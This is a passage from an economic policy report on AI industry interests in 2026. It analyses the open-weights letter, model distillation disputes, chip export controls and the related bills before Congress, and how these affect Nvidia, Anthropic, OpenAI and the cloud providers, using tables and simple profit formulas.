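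The public had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3 appeared, because of the June suspension. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation mostly matters in post-training, the late stage in which a developer refines a model for particular tasks. A few weeks might therefore have been enough to help. Anthropic had also accused Moonshot in February of sending about 3.4 million queries to earlier Claude models to train its own. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

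Even successful distillation has limits. Suppose a copied model has a small chance, ε, of departing from the original's behaviour at each step of a task with T steps. If the steps are independent, then

chance of at least one departure = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a copied model has a 1 percent chance of error at each step, it has a 63 percent chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. Taboga notes that the copy learned from the original's successful path, so it may have no examples of how to recover after an error. A copied model could therefore do well on short tests and badly on long jobs, for which customers pay closed labs the most.

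OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning Washington about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, said the scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. An OpenAI spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness", but called for a national framework to evaluate new models.

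Twenty-five companies and organisations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026) on 24 July. They included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and argued that open models reduce prices, give customers more control and help defenders. They admitted that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that unlawful copying of closed models called for targeted legal remedies. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter didn't mention China or Moonshot.

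OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not initially sign the open-weights letter. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described them as the closed-model leaders with the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon, which it identifies as Anthropic's largest investor, had also signed by 28 July. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 names by 3 August, also includes SpaceX, the parent of Elon Musk's AI business.

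Anthropic never signed, and in his statement on 27 July Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He thought that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing for security, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He conceded that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

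He also said the United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and act against industrial-scale distillation. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities. Amodei agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that they help defenders more than attackers.

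### Who signed, and why

If companies follow their commercial interests, those that sell complements to open models should have signed, and those that sell substitutes should not have. Companies that sell both are harder to predict.

| Company | Commercial interest | Expected to sign? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | sells chips that run open and closed models | yes | signed on 24 July |
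| Replit | builds products on other companies' models | yes | signed on 24 July |
| Mistral | publishes model weights | yes | signed on 24 July |
| Microsoft | rents out computing power; owns part of OpenAI | unclear | signed on 24 July |
| Meta | uses models in its own products; has both open and closed ones | unclear | signed on 24 July |
| Google | sells closed models; also has a cloud and publishes small open models | unclear | signed that weekend |
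| Amazon | rents out computing power; invests in Anthropic and OpenAI | unclear | signed by 28 July |
| OpenAI | sells mostly closed models | no | signed that weekend |
| Anthropic | sells closed models | no | did not sign |

The theory fits the companies that sell complements or build on open models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Replit's president, Michele Catasta, who hoped that Chinese models would "apply some price pressure" on the industry. The theory is wrong about OpenAI and probably about SpaceX, since Musk's xAI sells closed models.

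Forlini suggests that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, shortly after the government forced Fable 5 offline. A company in that position could reasonably oppose a ban on its competitors' models if it thought the government might use the same power against its own.

Public pressure is a more likely reason than business interest for OpenAI and Google to have joined the second list after staying off the first. OpenAI does publish some open-weight models, and Google can earn money by renting out the machines that run them, but neither company's business changed between Friday and Sunday. Signing also committed them to little, since the letter left room for laws against unlawful copying and didn't require anyone to publish anything.

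On 27 July Nvidia launched its next project, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which involves more than a signature because members share open tools for AI safety and cybersecurity. According to Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, neither Google nor OpenAI joined. Staying out fits their commercial interests better than signing did, although a company can have many reasons for not joining a competitor's or supplier's project.

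Anthropic behaved as the theory predicted, but refusing to sign was not the same as asking for a ban. The refusal made Anthropic look more protectionist than OpenAI, even though both companies had warned Washington about open weights and now officially opposed banning them.

### Meta and Mistral

Meta used to be the clearest example of a giant company with an interest in free models. It earns most of its money from advertising, so it could publish its Llama models without giving up much revenue. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, describes how openness could benefit such a "rogue" technology giant by improving its products in neighbouring markets, attracting scarce researchers and giving it influence over industry standards. Free models would also make it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge high prices. Azoulay and his co-authors doubted that Meta's commitment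 to openness would survive competitive pressure.

Their doubt was partly justified. In April 2026, Meta replaced Llama with the Muse family, whose first model, Muse Spark, was closed. A company that sells its best model or keeps it to itself has more to lose from free alternatives than one that gives its best model away. Yet Meta signed the letter on the first day and released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August. It may want to keep its strongest models closed while using weaker open ones to hold down its rivals' prices. A limit that applied only to highly capable models would then hurt Meta much less than it would have in the Llama years.

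Mistral, a French developer, has no advertising business to pay for its models. It publishes some weights and earns money from hosted access, commercial licences and helping customers run models on their own machines. Open weights attract customers who want to keep their data in-house or avoid depending on an American lab, and they are much of what distinguishes Mistral from bigger competitors. A general limit on publishing weights would therefore hurt it badly.

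A ban on *Chinese* open weights might help Mistral, because customers who wanted to run their own models would have fewer suppliers. Since the letter didn't mention China, Mistral's signature doesn't show how it would view that narrower ban. The same uncertainty applies to American companies that publish weights, including Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models.

### What share prices suggest

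Taboga compared market moves around the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. For each asset, he measured the percentage change in closing price from the first day of a short window to the last. R1 came out on 20 January, but prices mostly moved several days later, so he used 24 to 27 January. For K3 he used 15 to 17 July.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
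| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI futures | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | no data | −1.8% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |

Taboga interprets the two episodes differently. DeepSeek claimed to have trained and run a near-frontier model very cheaply, which suggested that the industry might need fewer chips. This matches the earlier example in which the open model needs a quarter as much computing power and the computing firms lose. K3's price was much closer to those of the leading American models, so it looked more like another supplier than a cheaper technology. That was bad news for Zhipu and MiniMax, which also sold near-frontier models but had no large cloud or consumer business. Shares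 in Alibaba and Tencent, which had such businesses, barely moved.

He warns that none of this proves causation. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were revaluing semiconductor companies, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Other news could have made the falls larger or smaller than the model alone would have. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures that people traded on cryptocurrency exchanges before either company had listed its shares, and such markets can have few traders and unreliable prices.

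The pattern is even less consistent when the falls are compared with the Nasdaq's. Anthropic's futures fell by less than the index, so there is no sign that K3 hurt Anthropic more than the average large technology company. OpenAI's fell by about two percentage points more than the index. If open models raise demand for chips, one might expect K3 to have helped Nvidia. Nvidia's shares also fell, but by less than the semiconductor index.

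Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the best American labs were not the firms most exposed to a new open model, so they would not make the largest percentage gain from stopping one. Their gain could still be large in dollars. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and 1.8 percent of that is about $17 billion. Even a tenth of that amount would be far more than the cost of complying with a transparency law, though the $17 billion is not an estimate of what K3 cost Anthropic.

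### Who would gain from a limit

The firms that lost most in July wouldn't necessarily gain from a limit on open weights. Zhipu might have benefited if regulators had stopped K3 alone, but it publishes open weights itself and is Chinese, so most of the limits Washington has discussed would hurt it too.

| Limit | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| American companies may not use Chinese open-weight models | American closed labs; open-weight developers outside China | Chinese developers; American companies that build on their models |
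| Nobody may publish weights above a set level of capability | closed labs | developers of advanced open models; companies that host them |
| The law punishes unauthorised distillation | labs whose models others copy | developers that depend on copying |
| Every highly capable model must pass a safety test before release | labs that can pass by adding filters | developers whose models must stay safe after modification |

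Chipmakers would probably lose from the first two limits, unless customers moved all their work to closed models that used just as much computing power.

Amodei rejects the first limit and supports the last two. Anthropic could gain from both, whatever his motives. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic's own models too, but if regulators tested the complete service, Anthropic would get credit for filters and monitoring that an open-weight developer can't provide. Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. If regulators want to know how much harm a released model could do, they have to consider what people can do with it after removing its safeguards. Amodei says testing should settle whether open models are riskier, and he points to research on training methods that could make them safer. If those methods work, more open models could pass the tests.

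Measures short of a ban have already slowed some open-weight competitors. In late November, people familiar with Zhipu told reporters that its next flagship model was behind schedule, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation, according to The Business Times. The labs could do this without a new law, by detecting and closing suspicious accounts. A new American restriction on overseas computing power threatened to delay both Zhipu and Moonshot further. A source close to Moonshot thought the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that computing power entirely.

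Limits could also come from China. On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on advanced AI and required companies to register certain technology transfers immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft's technical thresholds include two trillion parameters. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion. The restrictions would not cover access through websites and APIs. If the final rules made it hard to publish the weights of such a model abroad, Moonshot would have a reason to sell K3's successor as a closed service. American labs would still have to compete with it, but their customers could not download it and run it without paying Moonshot.

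## Chipmakers and export controls

Washington can also slow Moonshot and other Chinese labs before they have a model to publish, by limiting the chips they can train it on. Such limits take customers away from Nvidia but benefit OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by denying their competitors an essential input. American AI companies therefore have opposing interests in export controls, and Nvidia and Anthropic have argued about them publicly since 2025.

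### Who pays for a ban on chip sales

A chip seller's loss depends mostly on what it can do with the chips that China doesn't get:

seller's loss = q × (m_C − m_A) + F

Here q is the number of chips, m_C is the profit on each chip sold to China, and m_A is the profit on each chip in its next-best use. F is the future profit the seller loses if the ban helps a Chinese chipmaker become a stronger competitor.

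Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and Chinese customers have ordered 100,000 at $30,000 each, for a profit of $2 billion. Leaving F aside, a ban could cost the seller very different amounts.

| What happens to the chips after the ban | Seller's profit | Loss from the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers buy them at $28,000 | $1.8bn | $200m |
| Nobody else wants them, and the seller hasn't made them yet | none | $2bn |
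| Nobody else wants them, and the seller has already made them | −$1bn | $3bn |

When chips are scarce, a ban costs the seller little at first because customers elsewhere are waiting to buy them. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes shortages of manufacturing capacity, packaging and memory, so Nvidia's position with its newest chips has probably been close to the top row. In that case, F may be its main concern.

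An American lab is in a much better position because it doesn't export chips and so pays almost nothing to comply. In Salop and Scheffman's condition for raising rivals' costs, the lab's own cost increase, C_α, is about zero, so any increase in the price it can charge is extra profit. The lab may also pay less for chips if those meant for China are sold in the US instead. If the extra supply lowered prices by 2 percent, a lab that spent $5 billion a year on chips would save $100 million.

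Open weights limit this gain. A shortage of chips restricts how many customers Moonshot can serve on its own machines, but it doesn't stop an American company from downloading Kimi K3 and running it on Nvidia chips in Virginia. The controls help American labs more by delaying new Chinese models than by limiting the use of existing ones.

### Two arguments about the national interest

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the company's case to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He also thought America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

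Opponents of export controls argue that programmers who learn CUDA, Nvidia's software, tend to keep buying Nvidia's chips. If Chinese companies can't buy those chips, the argument goes, they will buy from Huawei, which can then produce in bulk, improve its designs and eventually compete abroad. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece that mostly favours the controls, calls this the strongest argument against them. Opponents add that revenue from chip sales pays for research that keeps American companies ahead.

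Anthropic's case for export controls is based on what people could do with the chips. It expects AI systems to become powerful enough to change the military balance between countries. It also thinks computing power is one of America's largest advantages over China, and that the United States should protect that advantage while it lasts. Amodei has argued that a longer lead would also give American labs room to slow down for safety.

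The two companies agree that China wants to make its own chips, but disagree about whether selling it American chips would slow that effort. If Chinese companies are free to choose which chips they buy, each Nvidia chip they buy may be a lost sale for Huawei. But if the Chinese government protects Huawei anyway, selling Nvidia's chips gives China more computing power without holding Huawei back much.

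Each view has some evidence behind it. Nvidia still outsold Huawei in China in 2025, so many customers preferred its chips when they could get them. But in August 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying an Nvidia chip that the US government had just agreed to let Nvidia sell there. Huawei may therefore get a protected home market whatever the United States does, which weakens Nvidia's argument.

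### The Diffusion Rule

The United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced the much wider AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, countries such as China and Russia remained cut off, and most others faced a cap on the number of advanced chips they could import.

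The caps would have cost Nvidia sales in countries that were neither allies nor adversaries. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) reported the company's attack on the rule the same day. Nvidia called the rule "misguided" in the title of its statement and argued that leadership in computing had long given America global influence, and that the government had been wise not to dictate how companies designed and marketed their products.

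In April 2025, Anthropic recommended that the Trump administration keep the rule and strengthen it. Anthropic wanted more money for enforcement and a lower limit on how much buyers in the capped countries could purchase without a licence, because smugglers could divide a large order into small ones. As examples of smuggling, it cited chips hidden in fake pregnancy bumps and chips shipped with live lobsters.

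Nvidia dismissed these claims as "tall tales" and said America couldn't win in AI by manipulating regulators. In this report's terms, Nvidia was accusing Anthropic of being a bootlegger, a firm that backs regulation for its own profit.

Anthropic stood to gain from the rule, but it also asked for countries with secure data centres to be able to get more chips through agreements with the American government. That would have helped Nvidia too. The request fits a concern about where chips end up better than an attempt to keep them from competitors.

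Later evidence favoured Anthropic on the general question of smuggling. In December 2026, Huang admitted to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

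### The H20 ban and its reversal

Trump had already imposed a narrower restriction in April 2025, when the government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay just within the existing limits. MSNBC's *Nvidia says it follows export laws 'to the letter'* reports that Nvidia expected $5.5 billion in costs. Nvidia eventually recorded a smaller charge, about $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials.

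The loss was this large because Nvidia had already made or ordered the H20 chips, and customers elsewhere could buy better ones (the bottom row of the earlier table). AMD had its own weaker chip for China, the MI308, and warned investors of a charge of up to $800 million, about 3 percent of its revenue in the previous year. Nvidia's estimated charge was about 4 percent of its own revenue in the previous year. The ban therefore hurt the two companies about equally relative to their size and gave neither an obvious advantage.

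The government reversed the ban in July. By August it planned to approve H20 exports in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls* (2025) reported that Huang was still asking for looser controls in September and avoided saying whether Nvidia was getting its licences.

Nvidia's annual reports show how much the Chinese market was worth before the ban. The figures include Hong Kong and cover all of Nvidia's products, including chips for video games.

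| Financial year ending in January | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1bn | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8bn | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3bn | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1bn | 13% |

Nvidia's Chinese business kept growing under the early controls because the company could design new chips to fit each limit, though its sales elsewhere grew faster. By August 2026, its revenue from chips for Chinese data centres was "near zero", according to a company statement that Reuters cited in an explainer carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Nvidia's total revenue still grew fast. It might have grown more with China, but the company didn't need Chinese data centres to pay for its research.

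### The H200 decision

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department published its conditions for selling a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* reports that an outside reviewer had to check the chips before export and that Nvidia had to keep enough supply in the United States. China could import at most half as many chips as American customers bought. The policy also covered AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Nvidia said it applauded the decision to let America's chip industry compete.

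The 25 percent payment made these sales less attractive than they might seem. If t is the government's share, selling to China beats selling elsewhere only if

p_C × (1 − t) > p_A

where p_C is the Chinese price and p_A is the price another customer would pay. In the earlier example, another customer would pay $28,000, so the seller would need at least $37,333 from a Chinese buyer. While chips were scarce, permission to sell to China could be worth very little. It would be worth much more in a glut, when there might be no other customer.

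Nvidia resisted some of the licensing conditions, including a requirement to know who its customers were, according to a Reuters report relayed in *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (Tahir, 2026). By late February it had sold no H200s to China, according to an official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The government kept approving sales, and by 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped as of that month, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

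Nvidia won the H200 decision with little formal lobbying for a company of its size, having reported spending about $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024. Much of its influence came from Huang, who lobbied for months and had become close to Trump. Nvidia also reportedly gave $25 million towards the new White House ballroom. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, says the gift came months before the H200 approval. That timing doesn't prove the gift caused the approval.

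There is better evidence that Nvidia tried to influence the details. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* describes a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. According to the summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions, and Nvidia asked Chinese customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, for comments. Teter then presented their views to American officials on a call that a Commerce official had asked him to join. Companies often comment on rules that affect them, but some of these comments came from the foreign buyers the conditions were meant to restrain. If the department weakened the conditions as a result, that would be regulatory capture, but the summary does not establish whether it did.

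### Three bills in the defence bill

The H20 and H200 decisions showed that a president could change chip policy almost at will. Members of Congress responded with three bills that would write stricter controls into law. They want to attach the bills to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy bill.

| Bill | What it would do | Who bears the direct cost | Who else could gain |
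|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China | Nvidia and AMD | American labs; Huawei |
| Chip Security Act | make chipmakers track advanced chips and report suspected diversion | Nvidia and AMD | lawful buyers who might otherwise face a ban |
| MATCH Act | press allies to stop selling and servicing chipmaking tools for China | ASML and Tokyo Electron | Nvidia, AMD and American labs; Chinese toolmakers |

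Representative Brian Mast's original OVERWATCH Act would require a licence for each sale and notice to Congress before approval. Newsmax reports that he modelled this on Congress's review of major arms sales. The version lawmakers circulated in November 2026 is much harsher and would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Korea Times reports in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* that the Senate version contains all three chip bills.

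Political support for export controls grew after the *New York Times* reported in late October that American officials suspected a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of working for Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The Chinese government denied the claim about her, and Megaspeed denied wrongdoing.

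A year earlier, party leaders had let the GAIN AI Act drop out of the defence bill after Huang met Trump. The act would have given American chip buyers priority. In November 2026, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and his Democratic counterpart, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune said new limits were very likely. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a Politico report that Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December.

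The scandal was only one reason. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November, which gave Republicans a reason to settle the terms before January. The Senate had also added the OVERWATCH provisions in July, before the scandal broke. The scandal then made it harder for leaders to remove them the way they had removed the GAIN AI Act.

As of 3 December 2026, none of the three bills was law, and negotiators still had to settle the final text. Trump had not endorsed them, though the White House had contributed to the OVERWATCH provisions. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple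 of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

### Nvidia's change of position

On 30 November, the day before Huang's closed-door questioning by House committees, Nvidia said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to "countries of concern", and how many. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* called the announcement a major policy shift.

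The scandal and the new support for the bills in Congress can explain why Nvidia changed its position between September and November. The loss of its Chinese data-centre sales can't explain the change, because Nvidia had reported near-zero revenue from them in August and was still fighting the restrictions in late September. According to a Politico report relayed by Asianet Newsable, Nvidia and AMD asked the Trump administration at that time to press Congress to drop the chip provisions, arguing that overly broad limits would make China develop its own chips faster.

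Nvidia also had a reason to fight for the Chinese market, even though it was selling almost nothing there. The government had approved nearly 880,000 chips for China. If the two companies earned a hypothetical $10,000 on each chip, the approvals could be worth about $8.8 billion once shipments started. A president can restart sales with a new policy, but a permanent ban in law would block those sales, and the earnings from them, until Congress repealed it.

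Calling the November statement a "shift" also overstates what Nvidia committed to. The company didn't endorse the OVERWATCH Act or say how strict the limits should be. Leaders of both parties already supported restrictions, so Nvidia's openness to them was unlikely to affect the outcome but could earn it goodwill. Backing a law to limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips overseas was a more expensive concession, because that access remained a source of demand for its products. Still, Nvidia seems to have changed its tactics more than its view of its interests. When House members questioned Huang the next day, he repeated his argument that controls would hand China's market to Huawei.

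### Tracking chips

The Chip Security Act would cost chipmakers money, but it might protect some of their legal sales. Officials who can't tell a legitimate buyer in Malaysia from a smuggler may restrict sales to both. Nvidia faces this risk. In mid-November, the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

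A chipmaker comes out ahead if tracking reduces the risk of a wider ban by enough to cover its costs:

gain = (b₀ − b₁) × L − c × N − D

b₀ and b₁ are the chances of a wider ban without and with tracking, and L is the yearly profit from legal sales that such a ban would stop. The cost of tracking is c for each of N chips. D is the profit the company loses when tracking puts off buyers who would have passed the chips on to China.

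Suppose a chipmaker earns $10 billion a year from legal sales to a region, tracking a million chips costs $50 each, and D is $300 million. Tracking then costs $350 million in total. If it cuts the chance of a ban from 10 percent to 5 percent, it saves an expected $500 million, and the chipmaker gains $150 million. If it cuts the chance only to 8 percent, it saves an expected $200 million, and the chipmaker loses $150 million.

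The result depends heavily on whether officials trust the tracking system. D is also awkward for a chipmaker to discuss, because the company has usually already sold a smuggled chip at full price. In a shortage, D would be small because honest customers would buy the same chips.

Nvidia has already built a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the tool lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips when the Commerce Department inspects a customer. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Since 30 November, Nvidia has required it for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States.

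A law would require AMD to do the same, and AMD would have to spread the development cost over fewer chips. Nvidia's position resembles OpenAI's when it asked for monitoring rules after building its own safeguards. But in September 2026, when Fleet Intelligence already existed, both chipmakers were asking for changes to the Chip Security Act. Nvidia apparently didn't think a small advantage over AMD was worth the extra duties.

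Its reluctance may be partly about foreign customers, who might not want an American company to know where their machines are. They would worry even more about a device that could turn the machines off. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia argues against requiring chips that can be disabled remotely without the user's consent. Tracking a chip doesn't require a kill switch, but a buyer who suspects that tracking will lead to one might choose a Huawei chip instead. A tracking law would not protect American chipmakers from that competition, even if it applied to all of them.

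### Chipmaking tools

The MATCH Act could help Nvidia in the way that chip controls help American labs, by restricting what Chinese competitors can buy. According to the Reuters explainer, the bill would make it harder for China to get the machines it needs to make chips that compete with Nvidia's, without directly restricting Nvidia's sales. Huawei's costs would rise and Nvidia would pay nothing, so Nvidia could be a bootlegger here even though it's the main loser from the OVERWATCH Act.

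How much it would gain depends on whether the OVERWATCH Act passes too.

| | Nvidia may sell to China | Nvidia may not sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| **China can buy foreign tools** | Nvidia competes with an improving Huawei | Huawei has the market to itself and can expand |
| **China can't buy foreign tools** | Nvidia competes with a weakened Huawei | Huawei has the market to itself but struggles to supply it |

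The bottom-left combination is best for Nvidia, and Huang warns about the top-right one. If Congress passes both bills, Nvidia won't gain any Chinese customers from a weaker Huawei, but Huawei will be less of a threat in other countries. The MATCH Act would also weaken Nvidia's argument against a chip ban, because Huawei couldn't make full use of a protected market without better machines.

Reports of Nvidia's lobbying in September name the OVERWATCH and Chip Security provisions as its particular concerns. This is consistent with Nvidia expecting to gain from the MATCH Act or being indifferent to it, but it's weak evidence, since Nvidia would naturally focus first on bills that would restrict its own products. AMD's interests are similar, as it would lose nothing under the MATCH Act and would face weaker Chinese competition.

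Toolmakers would bear the cost. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, even though the Dutch government has never let the company ship its most advanced machines there. The dispute is therefore about older machines and the maintenance of those already in Chinese factories. Like a chip seller, ASML would lose the sales it couldn't redirect to customers elsewhere. It could redirect some new machines, but not a maintenance contract for a machine in Shanghai.

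American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research have more mixed interests. American rules already limit what they can sell to China, and they have complained that Japanese and European competitors can sell similar equipment there. If the MATCH Act brought those competitors under the same limits, the American companies could gain relative to them. DuPont was in a similar position with CFCs, because an international limit suited it better than one that bound only American producers. But the American toolmakers would lose in absolute terms if tighter rules also stopped sales that are now legal.

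Naura and other Chinese toolmakers have the most to gain from a ban on foreign machines. They would have less foreign competition at home, and Chinese chip factories would have an urgent reason to help them improve. Huang's warning about Huawei therefore applies to them too, and the ban could eventually create new competitors for ASML and Applied Materials.

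## Cloud companies as buyers, sellers and investors

When export controls stop Nvidia from selling chips to China, more are left for American buyers. The hyperscalers are the biggest of those buyers, which gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google a reason to favor the controls. But they also rent computing power to foreign companies, sell other developers' models alongside their own, and own shares in labs they compete with, so the same rule can help one part of Amazon and hurt another.

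### Six roles in one company

Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, reseller, competitor and shareholder. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's services between May 2026 and April 2036. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud and keeps a fee, while offering its own Nova models. It owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic when the lab listed its shares on 19 November 2026.

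| Role | A rule that helps | A rule that hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Buys chips | priority for American buyers | tracking duties that make chips dearer |
| Rents out computing power | limits on foreign clouds | customer checks; limits on open-weight models |
| Sells other labs' models | quick, predictable approval of releases | an order to suspend a popular model |
| Trains its own models | duties that mostly burden other labs | the same duties, if it is less prepared |
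| Designs its own chips | export limits that push Nvidia's customers elsewhere | export limits that cover its own chips |
| Owns shares in labs | whatever makes the labs more valuable | whatever makes them less valuable |

The company's overall gain is the sum of these effects:

gain = ΔR + ΔF + ΔM + s × ΔL − ΔK

R is the cloud company's profit from renting out computing power, F its fees from selling other labs' models, and M its profit from its own models. L is the value of a lab in which it owns a share s, and K is what it pays for chips. Δ means the change the rule causes in each.

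Anthropic owes Amazon its $110 billion "regardless of actual usage", so a rule that reduces the use of Claude doesn't reduce the rent unless Anthropic runs out of money. Such a rule would more directly affect the fees that cloud companies earn on sales of Claude. Customers who bought through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft provided about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

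The earlier example used an invented figure of $130 million for the sales Anthropic lost when Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June. If 44 percent of those sales would have gone through the clouds, at a hypothetical fee of 20 percent, the three clouds together would have lost about $11 million in fees. By comparison, the rent Anthropic owes Amazon alone averages $11 billion a year.

### The GAIN AI Act

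The clearest clash between clouds and chipmakers was over the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored in 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* explains that the act would have given American companies a right of first refusal. Before a chipmaker could get a licence to sell advanced chips to China, it would have had to offer them to American buyers. It could then have exported whatever they didn't want, but not at better prices.

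Besides China, Russia and Venezuela, the bill's list of countries included any country that hosted, or planned to host, a military or intelligence base linked to one of those adversaries. A cloud company with data centres around the world might have had to wait while its competitors decided whether they wanted its chips. An exemption dealt with this by making it easier for trusted American companies to supply their own data centres abroad.

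The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed the bill, Microsoft publicly and Amazon privately. Nvidia opposed it, and Google and Meta did not comment.

**Was there a shortage?** Priority is only worth something if there is a queue. For a cloud company,

value of priority = n × w × π

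where n is the number of chips it orders, w is how many months sooner they arrive, and π is the monthly profit on each chip. A cloud that gets 50,000 chips three months early, and earns $1,000 a month on each, gains $150 million. If the chips were available immediately anyway, w is zero and so is the gain.

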